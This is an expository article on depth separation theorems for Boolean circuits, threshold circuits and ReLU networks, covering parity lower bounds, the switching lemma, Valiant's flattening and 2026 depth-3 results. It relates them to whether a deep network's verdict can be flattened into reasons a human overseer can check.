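# Depth separation theorems and the cost of flattening deep learned computation

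## Circuits, networks and what it means to flatten them

A depth separation theorem is a proof that computing some function takes few units in a circuit or neural network of one depth, but a very large number in any circuit or network of a smaller depth. Computer scientists proved the first strong depth separation theorems in the 1980s, for circuits made of AND and OR gates. Since 2016 they have proved similar theorems for neural networks, most recently in August 2026. These theorems are part of computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or machinery solving a problem takes.

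It also bears on a practical question about trained AI systems. Suppose a network takes in a loan file or a medical scan and outputs a verdict in a single pass, and its verdicts are good. An overseer who has to decide whether to rely on the verdict also wants a short list of reasons, each of which she can check without looking at the others. The network does not output such a list. It reached its verdict through many layers, with later layers working on the results of earlier ones, while the list has hardly any layers. To get from one to the other, somebody has to flatten the computation, that is, replace it with a shallower one that gives the same outputs or nearly the same. For some functions, depth separation theorems rule out a short result. It is harder to say whether learned judgments are like those functions, and whether every way of writing out reasons counts as flattening.

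### Circuits and formulas

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, which are simple operations on zeros and ones. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. One gate's output can feed several later gates. The size of the circuit is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

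Parity makes a good running example. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise, so on three bits it is 1 for 100, 010, 001 and 111. One way to compute it starts with the first two bits, which differ exactly when at least one of them is 1 and not both:

u = (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂).

The same three gates, applied to u and x₃, then give the parity of all three bits. The whole circuit has six AND and OR gates, and the longest path runs through four of them. (NOT gates usually do not count towards depth, as *Canonical Logic Programs are Succinctly Incomparable with Propositional Formulas* (2014) notes, and the counts here leave them out of the size as well.)

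A flat version of the same function lists the cases. The answer is 1 if only the first bit is on, or only the second, or only the third, or all three. Each case is an AND of three conditions, and an OR joins the four cases, which makes five gates and depth 2. An OR of ANDs like this is called a DNF (disjunctive normal form). It is a list of rules, any one of which is enough for the answer yes. An overseer can check each rule separately by asking whether every input that fits it has an odd number of ones. She needs only one correct rule that fits the input to confirm a yes, but to confirm a no she also has to know that the list is complete.

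On three bits, then, flattening reduces the number of gates by one. The oldest separation theorems are about what happens on longer strings.

A formula is a circuit in which each gate's result feeds only one later gate, so the diagram is a tree. The DNF is a formula, but the six-gate circuit is not, because two gates in its second half use u. Converting it to a formula requires computing u twice, which raises the total to nine gates at the same depth.

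Definitions of circuits and their size vary slightly. *An Improved Homomorphism Preservation Theorem From Lower Bounds in Circuit Complexity* (2016) counts gates and allows an AND or OR gate to take any number of inputs. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) gives each gate two inputs and counts all the nodes, including input variables, but notes that some definitions count edges instead. The choice of what to count rarely matters, since a circuit with S nodes has fewer than S² edges. The limit on inputs per gate matters much more when measuring depth. With two-input gates, a circuit of depth k can depend on at most 2ᵏ of its input bits, so a constant-depth circuit could not depend on all of its input once the input grew large enough. Theorems about constant depth therefore allow gates with any number of inputs.

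### Neural networks

A neural network is much the same thing with real numbers in place of bits. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for rectified linear unit) each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With [t]₊ for the larger of t and 0, Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, writes a network of depth k as

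N = Aₖ ∘ [·]₊ ∘ Aₖ₋₁ ∘ … ∘ [·]₊ ∘ A₁,

where each A stands for one round of weighting and adding, and the circles mean that the rounds follow one another from right to left. The layers of units between input and output are the hidden layers. Width is the largest number of units in any of them, and size is the total.

Three hidden units are enough for parity on three bits. Let s be the sum of the bits, so that s is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The expression

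[s]₊ − 2[s − 1]₊ + 2[s − 2]₊

comes to 0, 1, 0 and 1 for those four values, which is parity. This network has a single hidden layer, and its units do not correspond to the four rules of the DNF in any way. They count. So how flat a computation can get depends on what one is willing to accept as a single step, and an overseer who can take in a weighted sum at a glance is in a different position from one who can only tick off conditions.

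The depth of a network is the number of its hidden layers plus one, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. This is Safran's convention, and it matches the one for circuits, where the output gate also counts. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) likewise defines a network's depth as the length of the longest path through its graph. But many authors count differently. Mukherjee and Talukdar's survey, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), counts only hidden layers and notes that many others would call its 1-layer network a 2-layer one. A well-known 2016 theorem by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir therefore separates depth 3 from depth 2 in Safran's account, but 2-layer from 1-layer networks in the survey. Many of the theorems concern the value of exactly one extra layer, so it helps to check which convention each uses before comparing them.

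### What one hidden layer can do, and at what size

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that depth 2, meaning one hidden layer, is enough in principle to approximate as closely as one likes any continuous function on the unit cube, where every input lies between 0 and 1. His units were sigmoidal, meaning their output goes from 0 to 1 as the input goes from very negative to very positive. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved the same thing another way. Mukherjee and Talukdar credit Leshno and colleagues with showing in 1993 that a continuous activation function works if and only if it is not a polynomial, a condition ReLU meets. Such results are called universal approximation theorems.

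The universal approximation theorems do not specify how many units a network needs. Hornik and colleagues wrote that their results did not address this number. Cybenko suspected that the overwhelming majority of problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

In this field, whether a large number is manageable or hopeless depends on how it grows with the number of inputs, n. Polynomial growth is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth has n in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ.

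| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 60 | 3,600 | 216,000 | about 1.15 quintillion |

At n = 10 the last two columns are nearly equal. At n = 60, an overseer who checked one rule a second would get through 216,000 rules in two and a half days, but 2⁶⁰ rules would take her longer than the age of the universe. Complexity theorists treat polynomial growth as feasible and exponential growth as intractable, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives some caveats. This standard classes a useless method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps as feasible, and one that takes 2 to the power 0.000001n steps as intractable even though it would be fast on any input people are likely to meet.

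The simplest proof of universal approximation shows how the size of a network can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose we want to approximate, to within 0.1, a function of one input between 0 and 1 whose output changes no faster than its input (a Lipschitz constant of 1). We can divide the interval into ten equal pieces and give each piece a unit that switches on at its left end and adds the amount by which the function has changed since the previous cut. These ten units produce a staircase that stays within 0.1 of the target. The same method needs a hundred cells for two inputs and ten billion for ten. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the construction as essentially a lookup table.

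Functions with more structure can need far fewer hidden units. In *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks*, Chong (2020) proved a general bound that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, much as the grid does. He also proved that if the target is a polynomial of degree at most d in n inputs, then (n + d)!/(n! d!) hidden units are enough to reach any desired accuracy. For degree 3 and ten inputs, that is 286 units. Zhao describes a similar, older result, which Andrew Barron proved in 1993 for functions built mostly from slow waves rather than rapid ones. With k hidden units, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/k, and this bound does not depend on a grid.

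All these figures are upper bounds, so they give a number of units that is enough, but smaller constructions may exist. The exponential number of units in the grid construction is also not evidence that depth helps, because a deep network might need just as many for an arbitrary continuous function. A depth separation requires two proofs about one particular function. The first shows that a small deep network can compute it. The second, which is nearly always the harder one, establishes a lower bound by showing that no shallow network below a certain size can compute it, whatever its weights.

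### Exactly, everywhere or on average

A lower bound also has to specify what the shallow network fails to do. Exact computation means that the network agrees with the target at every point of some region. Approximation at every point requires the error to stay below a fixed tolerance everywhere. Approximation on average requires only that the expected error be small under a given probability distribution over inputs. Safran, for instance, uses the expected squared difference between network and target.

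Three-bit parity shows how far worst-case and average error can differ. Without the rule for 111, the DNF's three remaining rules no longer compute parity exactly, and the error at 111 is as large as it could be. But the shortened list is right seven times in eight if all eight inputs are equally likely, and always right if 111 never occurs. Cybenko similarly observed that a classifier with one hidden layer can make the share of misclassified points as small as one likes, but his theorem does not restrict where those points lie. An average guarantee therefore leaves a serious gap for an overseer who worries about rare and unusual inputs.

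A network that computes a function exactly also approximates it at every point, and one that stays within a tolerance at every point has a small average error under any distribution. A proof that every small shallow network has a large average error therefore also rules out close approximation at every point and exact computation, whereas a proof that rules out exact computation may not rule out approximation. Safran remarks that the average version is closer to learning, while the exact version is a stricter requirement on the shallow network and so can make lower bounds easier to prove.

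Krishnan and Mossel (2026) give an extreme case in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*. Their function pairs n input bits with the first n primes and outputs the square root of the product of the primes whose bits are 1. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, the input 101 gives √10. A ReLU network of depth n + 1 and constant width computes this function exactly by multiplying in one factor per layer. For any network of depth d and width w that computes it exactly, wᵈ must be at least a constant multiple of 2ⁿ. For n = 60 and depth 3, this requires a width on the order of a million.

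The proof works by counting paths through the network, of which there are only about wᵈ. On any input of zeros and ones, the network's output is a sum of some numbers from a fixed list, with one number for each path. None of the 2ⁿ square roots is a combination of the others with fractions as coefficients, so a list of fewer than 2ⁿ numbers cannot produce them all. The argument fails once the outputs are rounded, because the rounded values are no longer independent in this way. Krishnan and Mossel point out that a constant-depth circuit of size polynomial in n and N can compute the first N binary digits of the answer if it uses threshold gates. These gates output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring exact outputs, so this theorem is no obstacle for an overseer who needs only a yes or a no, or a risk score to two decimal places.

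### Three ways to write out a judgment

"Reasons that people can check" could mean several things, and each has a formal counterpart in circuit theory. The counterparts are DNFs, formulas and circuits, as *Average-case deterministic query complexity of boolean functions with fixed weight* (2024) defines them.

In a flat list of reasons, each reason is enough on its own for the verdict. Such a list corresponds to a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), like the four rules for parity on three bits.

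A tree of sub-questions splits the original question into smaller ones, and splits those again, until each is easy to answer directly. It corresponds to a formula, because each answer goes only to the question above it. A fact needed in two branches must therefore be worked out separately in each.

A circuit corresponds to a transcript, which is a numbered list of steps where each step can use the results of earlier ones, as in a mathematical proof. For parity on three bits, the first lines of the transcript would establish whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and any later line could use that result any number of times.

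## Shallow AND/OR circuits and the cost of parity, 1977 to 2026

The flat list of rules for parity had one gate fewer than the circuit on three bits, but it needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules on n bits, as the proof below shows.

In any DNF that computes parity, rules that contradict themselves fit no string and can be deleted. If one of the remaining rules left out the bit xᵢ, then flipping xᵢ in a string that fits the rule would give another string that fits it, and the DNF would output 1 on both. But the flip changes the number of ones by one, so one of the two strings has an even number of ones, and the DNF would be wrong about it. Every remaining rule must therefore mention all n bits, so it fits exactly one string. Half of the 2ⁿ strings have an odd number of ones, and each needs its own rule.

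For n = 100 this comes to 2⁹⁹, or about 6.3 × 10²⁹ rules. The list is a lookup table, and an overseer who had checked a billion entries would know nothing about the next one. Swapping AND and OR in the argument shows that a CNF (conjunctive normal form), which is an AND of ORs called clauses, also needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses to compute parity.

### A third layer

Adding one more layer eliminates nearly all of these gates. Split the hundred bits into ten blocks of ten. The whole string has an odd number of ones exactly when an odd number of blocks do, so the top of the circuit can be a DNF about blocks, with 2⁹ = 512 rules such as "block 1 is odd and blocks 2 to 10 are even". Each statement about a block is a CNF on that block's ten bits. An AND of ANDs is just a larger AND, so the DNF's AND gates merge with those of the CNFs, leaving three layers (OR, AND, OR). At the bottom, each of the ten blocks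 has 512 clauses for "odd" and 512 for "even", which all the rules share. The total is 10,240 clauses + 512 rules + 1 top OR = 10,753 gates.

A fourth layer allows each block to be divided into smaller blocks. With no limit on depth, a tree of two-bit parities computes the full parity with three gates for each of its 99 nodes.

| Depth | Arrangement for 100 bits | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | one rule for each odd string | about 6.3 × 10²⁹ |
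| 3 | ten blocks of ten bits | 10,753 |
| 4 | five groups of five blocks of four bits | 577 |
| 14 | a tree of two-bit parities | 297 |

These gate counts come from specific constructions and are not minimums. For example, using twelve blocks of eight or nine bits reduces the depth-3 count to 6,145. The ten-block design would grow to about 2.6 million gates if each rule needed its own copies of the clauses, as in a formula, instead of sharing them.

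The reasons are also of a different kind. A rule in the flat list depends on a hundred bits and covers one string, while a rule in the three-layer circuit depends on ten intermediate facts, such as "block 4 is odd", which the overseer can check one block at a time.

The third layer does not make the growth polynomial, though. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) gives a general construction that computes parity on n bits at depth d with about n · 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) gates. At depth 3 the exponent is √n, which is 10 for a hundred bits and 100 for ten thousand. Splitting the ten thousand bits into a hundred blocks of a hundred takes about 1.3 × 10³² gates, while the tree needs 29,997.

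### The lower bound at every fixed depth

In the early 1980s, Miklós Ajtai and, independently, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that no constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates computes parity. In other words, parity is not in AC0, the class of functions that such circuits can compute. The result holds for any fixed depth, whether 3 or 50, and for any arrangement of gates, not only blocks.

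Their bounds were only just superpolynomial. *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (Rossman, Servedio and Tan, 2015) gives Furst, Saxe and Sipser's bound as n raised to the power log log … log n, with 3d − 6 logarithms. For a million bits at depth 3, the triple logarithm is about 2, so the bound is around n² gates. Furst, Saxe and Sipser also showed that a better bound would settle a question about oracles, which are imaginary black boxes that every program may consult. It would prove that an oracle exists relative to which programs with polynomial memory can solve problems outside the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of problem classes built on NP. Andrew Yao proved a strong enough bound in 1985. Shortly afterwards, Johan Håstad proved that parity needs 2^Ω(n^(1/(d−1))) gates at depth d, where Ω means "at least some constant multiple of". This matches the block construction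 except for the constant in the exponent.

The match is even closer at depth 3. Gurumukhani, Kleber and colleagues (2026) report in *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in* that an argument by Ramamohan Paturi, Pavel Pudlák and Francis Zane gives a tight lower bound of a constant times n^(1/4) · 2^√n. Without the constant, this is about 3,200 for 100 bits. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of the lower bound for every fixed depth.

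### How the switching lemma works

Håstad's proof uses a difference in how parity and AND/OR gates behave when most of the inputs are fixed at random. Each input is left free with some small probability p and otherwise set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin. An OR gate with two hundred inputs almost certainly receives a 1 from one of them, and then its output no longer depends on the rest. Parity, however, always reduces to the parity of the free inputs or its opposite, whatever values the fixed inputs have.

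The switching lemma measures how much a two-layer circuit simplifies after the random fixing. The simplified circuit is compared to a decision tree, which reads one input at a time and chooses each input based on the values already read. The tree's depth is the largest number of inputs it may need to read. If each rule in a DNF mentions at most k inputs, then after the random fixing a decision tree of depth t can compute what is left, except with probability at most (5pk)ᵗ. This bound does not depend on the number of rules in the DNF. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and Zhong, 2026) quotes Håstad's result in this form.

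To see roughly why, suppose we read the rules in order and stop at the first one that the random values have not already made false. If p is much smaller than 1/k, this rule most likely has no free inputs left, so it is true, which makes the whole DNF true. The probability that it still contains a free input, which would require a question, is only around 2pk. The tree needs t questions only if this unlikely event keeps recurring, so the probability of needing that many shrinks exponentially as t grows. The hard part of the real proof is that the events are not independent, because rules share inputs.

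A decision tree of depth t can be written as a DNF with one rule for each path that ends in 1, or as a CNF with one clause ruling out each path that ends in 0. Each rule or clause involves at most t inputs. The lemma therefore lets us switch a DNF to a CNF or the reverse, which is how it got its name. After the switch, the formula's top gate is the same kind as the gate above it, so the two merge and the circuit loses a layer.

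Suppose a depth-3 circuit, an OR of ANDs of ORs, computes parity on a million bits with fewer than 2⁹⁰ gates, and let t = 92.

The first round leaves each input free with probability 1/10. Each bottom OR is a DNF whose rules have one input each, so k = 1 and 5pk is one half. It turns into a CNF with at most 92 inputs per clause, except with probability 2⁻⁹², and that CNF merges with the AND above it. About 100,000 inputs remain free.

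The second round leaves each remaining input free with probability 1/920. Here k = 92, so 5pk is again one half. Each middle gate, now a CNF with narrow clauses, switches to a DNF with at most 92 inputs per rule and merges with the OR at the top. About 109 inputs remain free.

The result is a DNF that computes the parity of about 109 bits, or its opposite, with each rule mentioning at most 92 of them. The proof at the start of this section rules out such a DNF. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰ switches, each failing with probability at most 2⁻⁹², so the chance that any of them fails is below one quarter. The chance that 92 or fewer inputs stay free is about 6 percent. These probabilities add up to less than 1, so some choice of random values makes every step succeed, and the 2⁹⁰-gate circuit cannot exist.

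Each further layer in the original circuit requires another round, which divides the number of free inputs by about 10t. The proof reaches a contradiction as long as n is larger than (10t)^(d−1). *Separating Circuits* (2021) uses this induction to obtain a lower bound of 2^(n^(1/(d−1))/10). For a million bits at depth 3, that bound is 2¹⁰⁰, whereas the true figure is near 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Small shallow AND/OR circuits cannot even approximate parity. Jin-Yi Cai showed, as Rossman, Servedio and Tan recount, that constant-depth circuits of subexponential size agree with parity on barely more than half of all inputs, about as many as random guessing. An overseer who would accept rules that are right in most cases therefore still can't use such a circuit for parity. This hardness depends on the kind of gate, since small shallow circuits can compute parity if their gates can count.

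Top-down proofs start at the output gate. If an OR gate is correct and has few inputs, at least one of the subcircuits feeding it must output 1 on a large share of the yes-cases and on none of the no-cases, so one can follow that subcircuit downwards and look for a mistake. Håstad, Stasys Jukna and Pudlák used this method for depth 3 in the 1990s, but it did not reach depth 4 until 2023. *Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths* (Korten, 2026) extended it to every fixed depth, with an essentially tight bound for parity. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra autonomously generated the first version of that proof, with a weaker exponent, and Korten's paper gives two improvements.

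### One layer fewer

Parity needs large circuits at every fixed depth, so it cannot show that small circuits of depth 5 can compute something that small circuits of depth 4 cannot. Showing this requires a function that small circuits can compute at depth d but not at depth d − 1. Sipser found such functions in 1983, and Håstad made the gap exponential. The functions alternate ORs and ANDs in d layers, like the question of whether a player in a game has a move such that, for every reply, the player has a further move, and so on for d turns.

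Sipser's and Håstad's theorems concern circuits that are right on every input. Rossman and colleagues removed that condition. For every depth d ≥ 2, they give an explicit function of n bits that can be computed by a depth-d formula of size proportional to n. Any circuit of depth d − 1 that agrees with this function on slightly more than half of all inputs has size at least exp(n^Ω(1/d)). Ordinary random fixing of input bits would destroy the function's structure along with the circuit's, so their proof uses random projections, which also set groups of input bits equal to one another.

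Removing a single level from a small tree of sub-questions can therefore make it exponentially larger, even if the tree shares no intermediate results and the flattened version only has to answer slightly better than guessing. The theorem applies to functions constructed for this purpose and does not show how common such functions are.

### Valiant's flattening

Even if flattening a circuit takes exponentially many gates in the worst case, the exponent might be kept small, and Leslie Valiant gave a general method for reducing it in 1977. His method converts any circuit with two-input gates, size proportional to n and depth proportional to log n into an OR of ANDs of ORs with 2^O(n/log log n) gates, where O means "at most some constant multiple of". This is a modest saving over the 2ⁿ rows in the truth table of a function on n bits, since log log n is only a little over 4 for a million bits.

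The method is to guess some intermediate results and check them. Each gate gets the number of its layer, counted from the inputs upwards and written in binary. Every wire runs from a lower-numbered gate to a higher-numbered one, and the wires are grouped by the position of the first binary digit, from the left, in which those two numbers differ. With depth around log n there are only about log log n positions, so at least one group contains no more than about n/log log n wires. Cutting the wires in that group halves the depth, because the numbers still increase along every remaining wire after that digit is deleted from all of them. After a fixed number of such cuts, the remaining pieces are so shallow that each depends on only nᵋ bits, including values on cut wires, for a small ε of one's choice.

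The depth-3 circuit then has one branch under its top OR for each assignment of values to the cut wires. Within a branch, an AND checks that every assigned value matches what the piece below it produces, and that the final output is 1. Each check involves few bits, so a CNF of manageable size can perform it, and the CNF's top AND merges with the AND above. The ten-block circuit for parity is a small example, with the ten block results as the assigned values.

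For any particular input only one set of guesses is correct, and someone who already has it needs to look at only one branch. The exponential size comes from writing out a branch for every set of guesses that might be needed. A written account of one case can leave out the other branches, which a list of rules covering all cases must include.

In *Circuit Depth Reductions*, Golovnev, Kulikov and Williams dropped the condition on depth. They proved that any circuit with s gates, however deep, can be written as an OR of at most 2^(s/3.9) CNFs whose clauses have at most 16 inputs. This improves on the truth table only when s is below 3.9n, so it helps only with the smallest circuits.

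Valiant was interested in the contrapositive. If an explicit function needed more than 2^O(n/log log n) gates at depth 3, then no circuit of linear size and logarithmic depth could compute it. Nobody could prove such a depth-3 bound for an explicit function in the 1970s or for decades after. The best depth-3 lower bound was still 2^Ω(√n), the bound known for parity.

### Past the square root

*Optimal Depth-Three Circuits for Inner Product*, which appeared at a complexity theory conference in 2026, still listed the square root in the exponent as a major open barrier. In September 2026, Lecomte and Ramakrishnan showed in *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* that the majority function, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, does not break this barrier, although researchers had long expected it to. They built depth-d circuits of size 2^O(n^(1/(d−1))) for every symmetric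 function, one whose output depends only on how many inputs are 1, so no symmetric function is much harder than parity for a shallow circuit.

In a preprint dated September 23, 2026, OpenAI got past the barrier at depth 3 with a function that is far from symmetric. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the company's AI-generated mathematics, states the result as follows. The function is computable in polynomial time, and for every constant A, circuits of the form OR-AND-OR need more than 2^(A√n) gates once n is large enough. The previous record had A = 1.282. OpenAI also published a version in the proof checker Lean. Within weeks Nikolai Chukhin had a larger bound that holds at every fixed depth from 3 upwards, and on October 18 Li and Zhong improved it again:

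| Result | Depth | Lower bound on size |
|---|---|---|
| Håstad, 1986 | every fixed d | 2^Ω(n^(1/(d−1))) |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 3 | more than 2^(A√n) for every A |
| Chukhin, 2026 | every fixed d ≥ 3 | 2^Ω((n log n / log log n)^(1/(d−1))) |
| Li and Zhong, October 2026 | every fixed d ≥ 3 | 2^Ω((n log n)^(1/(d−1))) |

The 2026 proofs share a framework. Suppose an OR of S CNFs computes a function that is 1 on at least a third of all inputs. Each CNF outputs 1 only where the function is 1, and together the CNFs cover all those inputs. At least one CNF must therefore output 1 on at least a 1/(3S) fraction of all inputs. If every CNF that outputs 1 only where the function is 1 does so on a tiny fraction of inputs, S has to be large.

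A function chosen at random would be hard for every CNF, but the theorem has to be about a specific function. OpenAI's solution was to make the random choice part of the input. Some input bits describe a polynomial and a hash function (a rule that scrambles a string into a shorter one), and the others give the point at which to evaluate it. A circuit for the whole function has to work for every description, including those that produce hard, random-looking behaviour. But n bits of description supply only enough randomness to rule out a limited number of CNFs at once, and there are far more CNFs than that.

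So the proofs simplify the CNFs first. As in the switching lemma, one fixes most of the inputs at random, but stops earlier. The clauses have about log S inputs to begin with. Instead of shrinking each CNF to something trivial, the new argument rewrites it as a weighted sum of CNFs with at most b inputs per clause. The absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1 on average, however many clauses there were. Stopping at width b leaves about b times as many inputs free. Working through the arithmetic in Li and Zhong's paper, and leaving out constants, gives

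log S ≥ (n · b)^(1/(d−1)).

When b is constant, this is Håstad's bound. The 2026 improvement comes entirely from letting b grow with n, which does not help for parity. If parity's m free bits are grouped into blocks of b, a CNF with clauses of only b inputs each can require every block to have an even number of ones. This CNF accepts only strings of even parity, and it covers a 2^(−m/b) fraction of all strings. That fraction grows as the clauses get wider, whereas for the new functions no CNF of moderate width covers more than about a 2^(−m) fraction, up to a constant in the exponent.

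The maximum b depends on how briefly a CNF of width b can be described, since the limited randomness has to rule out every description. Chukhin used a 2001 sparsification theorem by Russell Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane, which breaks a CNF into pieces with few clauses. The number of clauses in a piece still grows like bᵇ, which limits b to about log n / log log n. His target function takes bits x₀ to x₍ₐ₋₁₎, y₀ to y₍ₐ₋₁₎ and z₀ to z₍₂ₐ₋₂₎, and outputs the parity of all the products z₍ᵢ₊ⱼ₎xᵢyⱼ. For a = 2, this is the parity of z₀x₀y₀, z₁x₀y₁, z₁x₁y₀ and z₂x₁y₁.

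Li and Zhong describe a CNF by some of the strings on which it outputs 1, instead of listing its clauses. A clause with at most b inputs depends on at most b positions of a string. So if a CNF of width b accepts every string on a list, it must also accept any string that matches some listed string on each set of b or fewer positions. Suppose the list is 000 and 110. With b = 1, the first two positions may each be 0 or 1 and the last must be 0, so the list represents 000, 010, 100 and 110. With b = 2, the first two positions must also be equal, so the list represents only 000 and 110.

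Li and Zhong proved that any CNF of width b on m variables can be split into at most 2^(εm) separate pieces, each with a list of about 2^O(b) · log m strings. Their method looks for a pattern on at most b positions that occurs in some, but very few, of the accepted strings, and splits the set into the strings with that pattern and the strings without it. Taking the rare side shrinks the set enormously, so any branch can take it only a few times, which limits the number of pieces. When no rare patterns are left, a modest random sample of strings contains every pattern that occurs. The improvement from bᵇ to 2^O(b) is enough to raise b to about log n, which raises the bound. Li and Zhong used OpenAI's Codex substantially to explore proof ideas and audit the proofs.

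Their bound holds for Chukhin's function, for OpenAI's, and for a third called inverse trace, which treats the input as an element of a finite field, inverts it, and outputs one bit about the inverse. They also have an average-case result for inverse trace. Depth-3 circuits with up to 2^(n^(2/5)) gates agree with it on half of all inputs, within a fraction that shrinks like 2^(−n^(1/5) log n).

The improvement over parity is small. For a million bits, the extra logarithm multiplies the depth-3 exponent by about 4.5, ignoring constants, which nobody has worked out and which could be worse than parity's. The new bound is also well short of the exponent of n/log log n that Valiant's argument requires, and Li and Zhong show that at depth 3 their method cannot give an exponent beyond √(n log n). The size of the smallest depth-3 circuit for inverse trace is unknown. The best one they have is the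 full list of rules, which has exponentially many gates in n. At depth 9 they have a circuit with 2^O(√n log n) gates.

### Circuits of any depth

All of these exponential bounds require limited depth. For circuits of two-input gates with no depth limit, the known lower bounds for explicit functions were small multiples of n until November 24, 2026, when OpenAI posted its paper on the exponent of matrix multiplication. One step in that paper concerns element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all entries in a list are different. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the complexity theorists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that this step yields a superlinear lower bound for general circuits, which OpenAI had not pointed out.

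OpenAI's Lean proof covered a related kind of network and left the translation to Boolean circuits in prose. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from the proof-checking project Go Check Yourself, supplied that translation in Lean. Element distinctness on n input bits needs at least a constant times n(log n)^η gates for some η greater than zero, though the proof gives no value for η. The bound applies at any depth, so it also gives the kind of result for logarithmic-depth circuits that Valiant hoped to reach through depth-3 circuits. The strongest proven lower bound on an explicit function of n bits is barely more than n gates if depth is unlimited, and exponential in a power of n if depth is fixed.

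## Threshold circuits: shallow circuits that can count, 1990 to 2026

Shallow AND/OR circuits need many gates to compute parity because their gates cannot count. A threshold gate can count because it compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a set value, like a neuron with a yes-or-no output. Majority, AND and OR gates are special cases. With ten inputs of weight 1, a majority gate outputs 1 when the sum is at least 6, an AND gate when it is 10, and an OR gate when it is at least 1. TC0 is the class of functions that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates can compute. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, note that TC0 also captures what constant-depth neural networks can compute.

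### Parity with 101 gates

A depth-2 threshold circuit can compute parity on 100 bits with 101 gates, or on n bits with n + 1. Gate k in the first layer outputs 1 if at least k of the bits are 1, for each k from 1 to 100. When s bits are 1, the first s gates output 1 and the others output 0. The output gate gives the odd-numbered gates a weight of 1 and the even-numbered gates a weight of −1, so its sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − … with s terms, which is 1 if s is odd and 0 if s is even. A DNF for parity on 100 bits needs 6.3 × 10²⁹ rules. With different weights on the output gate, the circuit can compute any symmetric function.

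So flattening parity no longer requires an exponential increase in size once an overseer accepts "at least 37 of these 100 bits are 1" as a single step. She can check that step by counting, without looking at any other step. But it gives her a different kind of reason than a rule in a DNF does. Any one DNF rule is enough for a yes, whereas knowing that at least 37 bits are 1 doesn't determine the parity, so she needs the final score to get an answer.

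### A function that needs a third layer

András Hajnal, Wolfgang Maass, Pavel Pudlák, Mario Szegedy and György Turán found a function for which one layer of counting is not enough. They presented the result in 1987 and published the full paper in 1993. The function, inner product mod 2, takes two strings of n bits, x and y, and outputs 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. For x = 101 and y = 111 there are two such positions, so the output is 0.

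At depth 3 this is easy. The first layer has one AND gate for each position, and the other two layers compute the parity of the results as before. For n = 100 this takes 201 gates, with no weight other than 1 and −1. (Three layers of AND and OR gates do much worse. If each bottom gate has only two inputs, the smallest such circuit has about (9/5)ⁿ gates, up to a polynomial factor, according to *Optimal Depth-Three Circuits for Inner Product*.)

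Hajnal and his coauthors proved that the number of threshold gates in a depth-2 circuit must grow exponentially with n if the weights are integers that grow at most polynomially with n.

The first is known as the discriminator lemma. Suppose a circuit computes f, and its output gate outputs 1 exactly when at least t of the s gates below it do. Then at least t of those gates output 1 on every input where f is 1, and at most t − 1 do on every input where f is 0. The average number of gates that output 1 is therefore at least 1 higher over the first set of inputs than over the second. This difference is the sum of the differences for the individual gates, so at least one gate must output 1 more often on the first set, by a margin of at least 1/s. A small circuit must therefore contain a gate that predicts f noticeably better than chance.

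The second step shows that for inner product no small-weight gate is. Suppose n = 100 and a first-layer gate has weights that are all 1, 0 or −1. The gate's sum is a part from x plus a part from y. The part from x takes at most 101 values, so we can sort the strings x into at most 101 groups by that value. For every x in a group, the gate outputs 1 on the same strings y. In a table with a row for each x and a column for each y, the cells where the gate outputs 1 therefore form at most 101 rectangles, where a rectangle is a set of rows crossed with a set of columns.

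Inner product is almost evenly balanced on every large rectangle. Any two different rows of its table agree in exactly half of the columns, because if x and x′ differ in position i, flipping yᵢ changes whether their entries match. With entries written as +1 for even and −1 for odd, the rows are therefore perpendicular vectors, each with squared length 2ⁿ. By Pythagoras, the sum of r rows has squared length r · 2ⁿ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any c entries of that sum add up to at most √(r · c · 2ⁿ) in absolute value. Both r and c are at most 2ⁿ, so in any rectangle one answer outnumbers the other by at most 2^(3n/2), which is a 2^(−n/2) fraction of the whole table.

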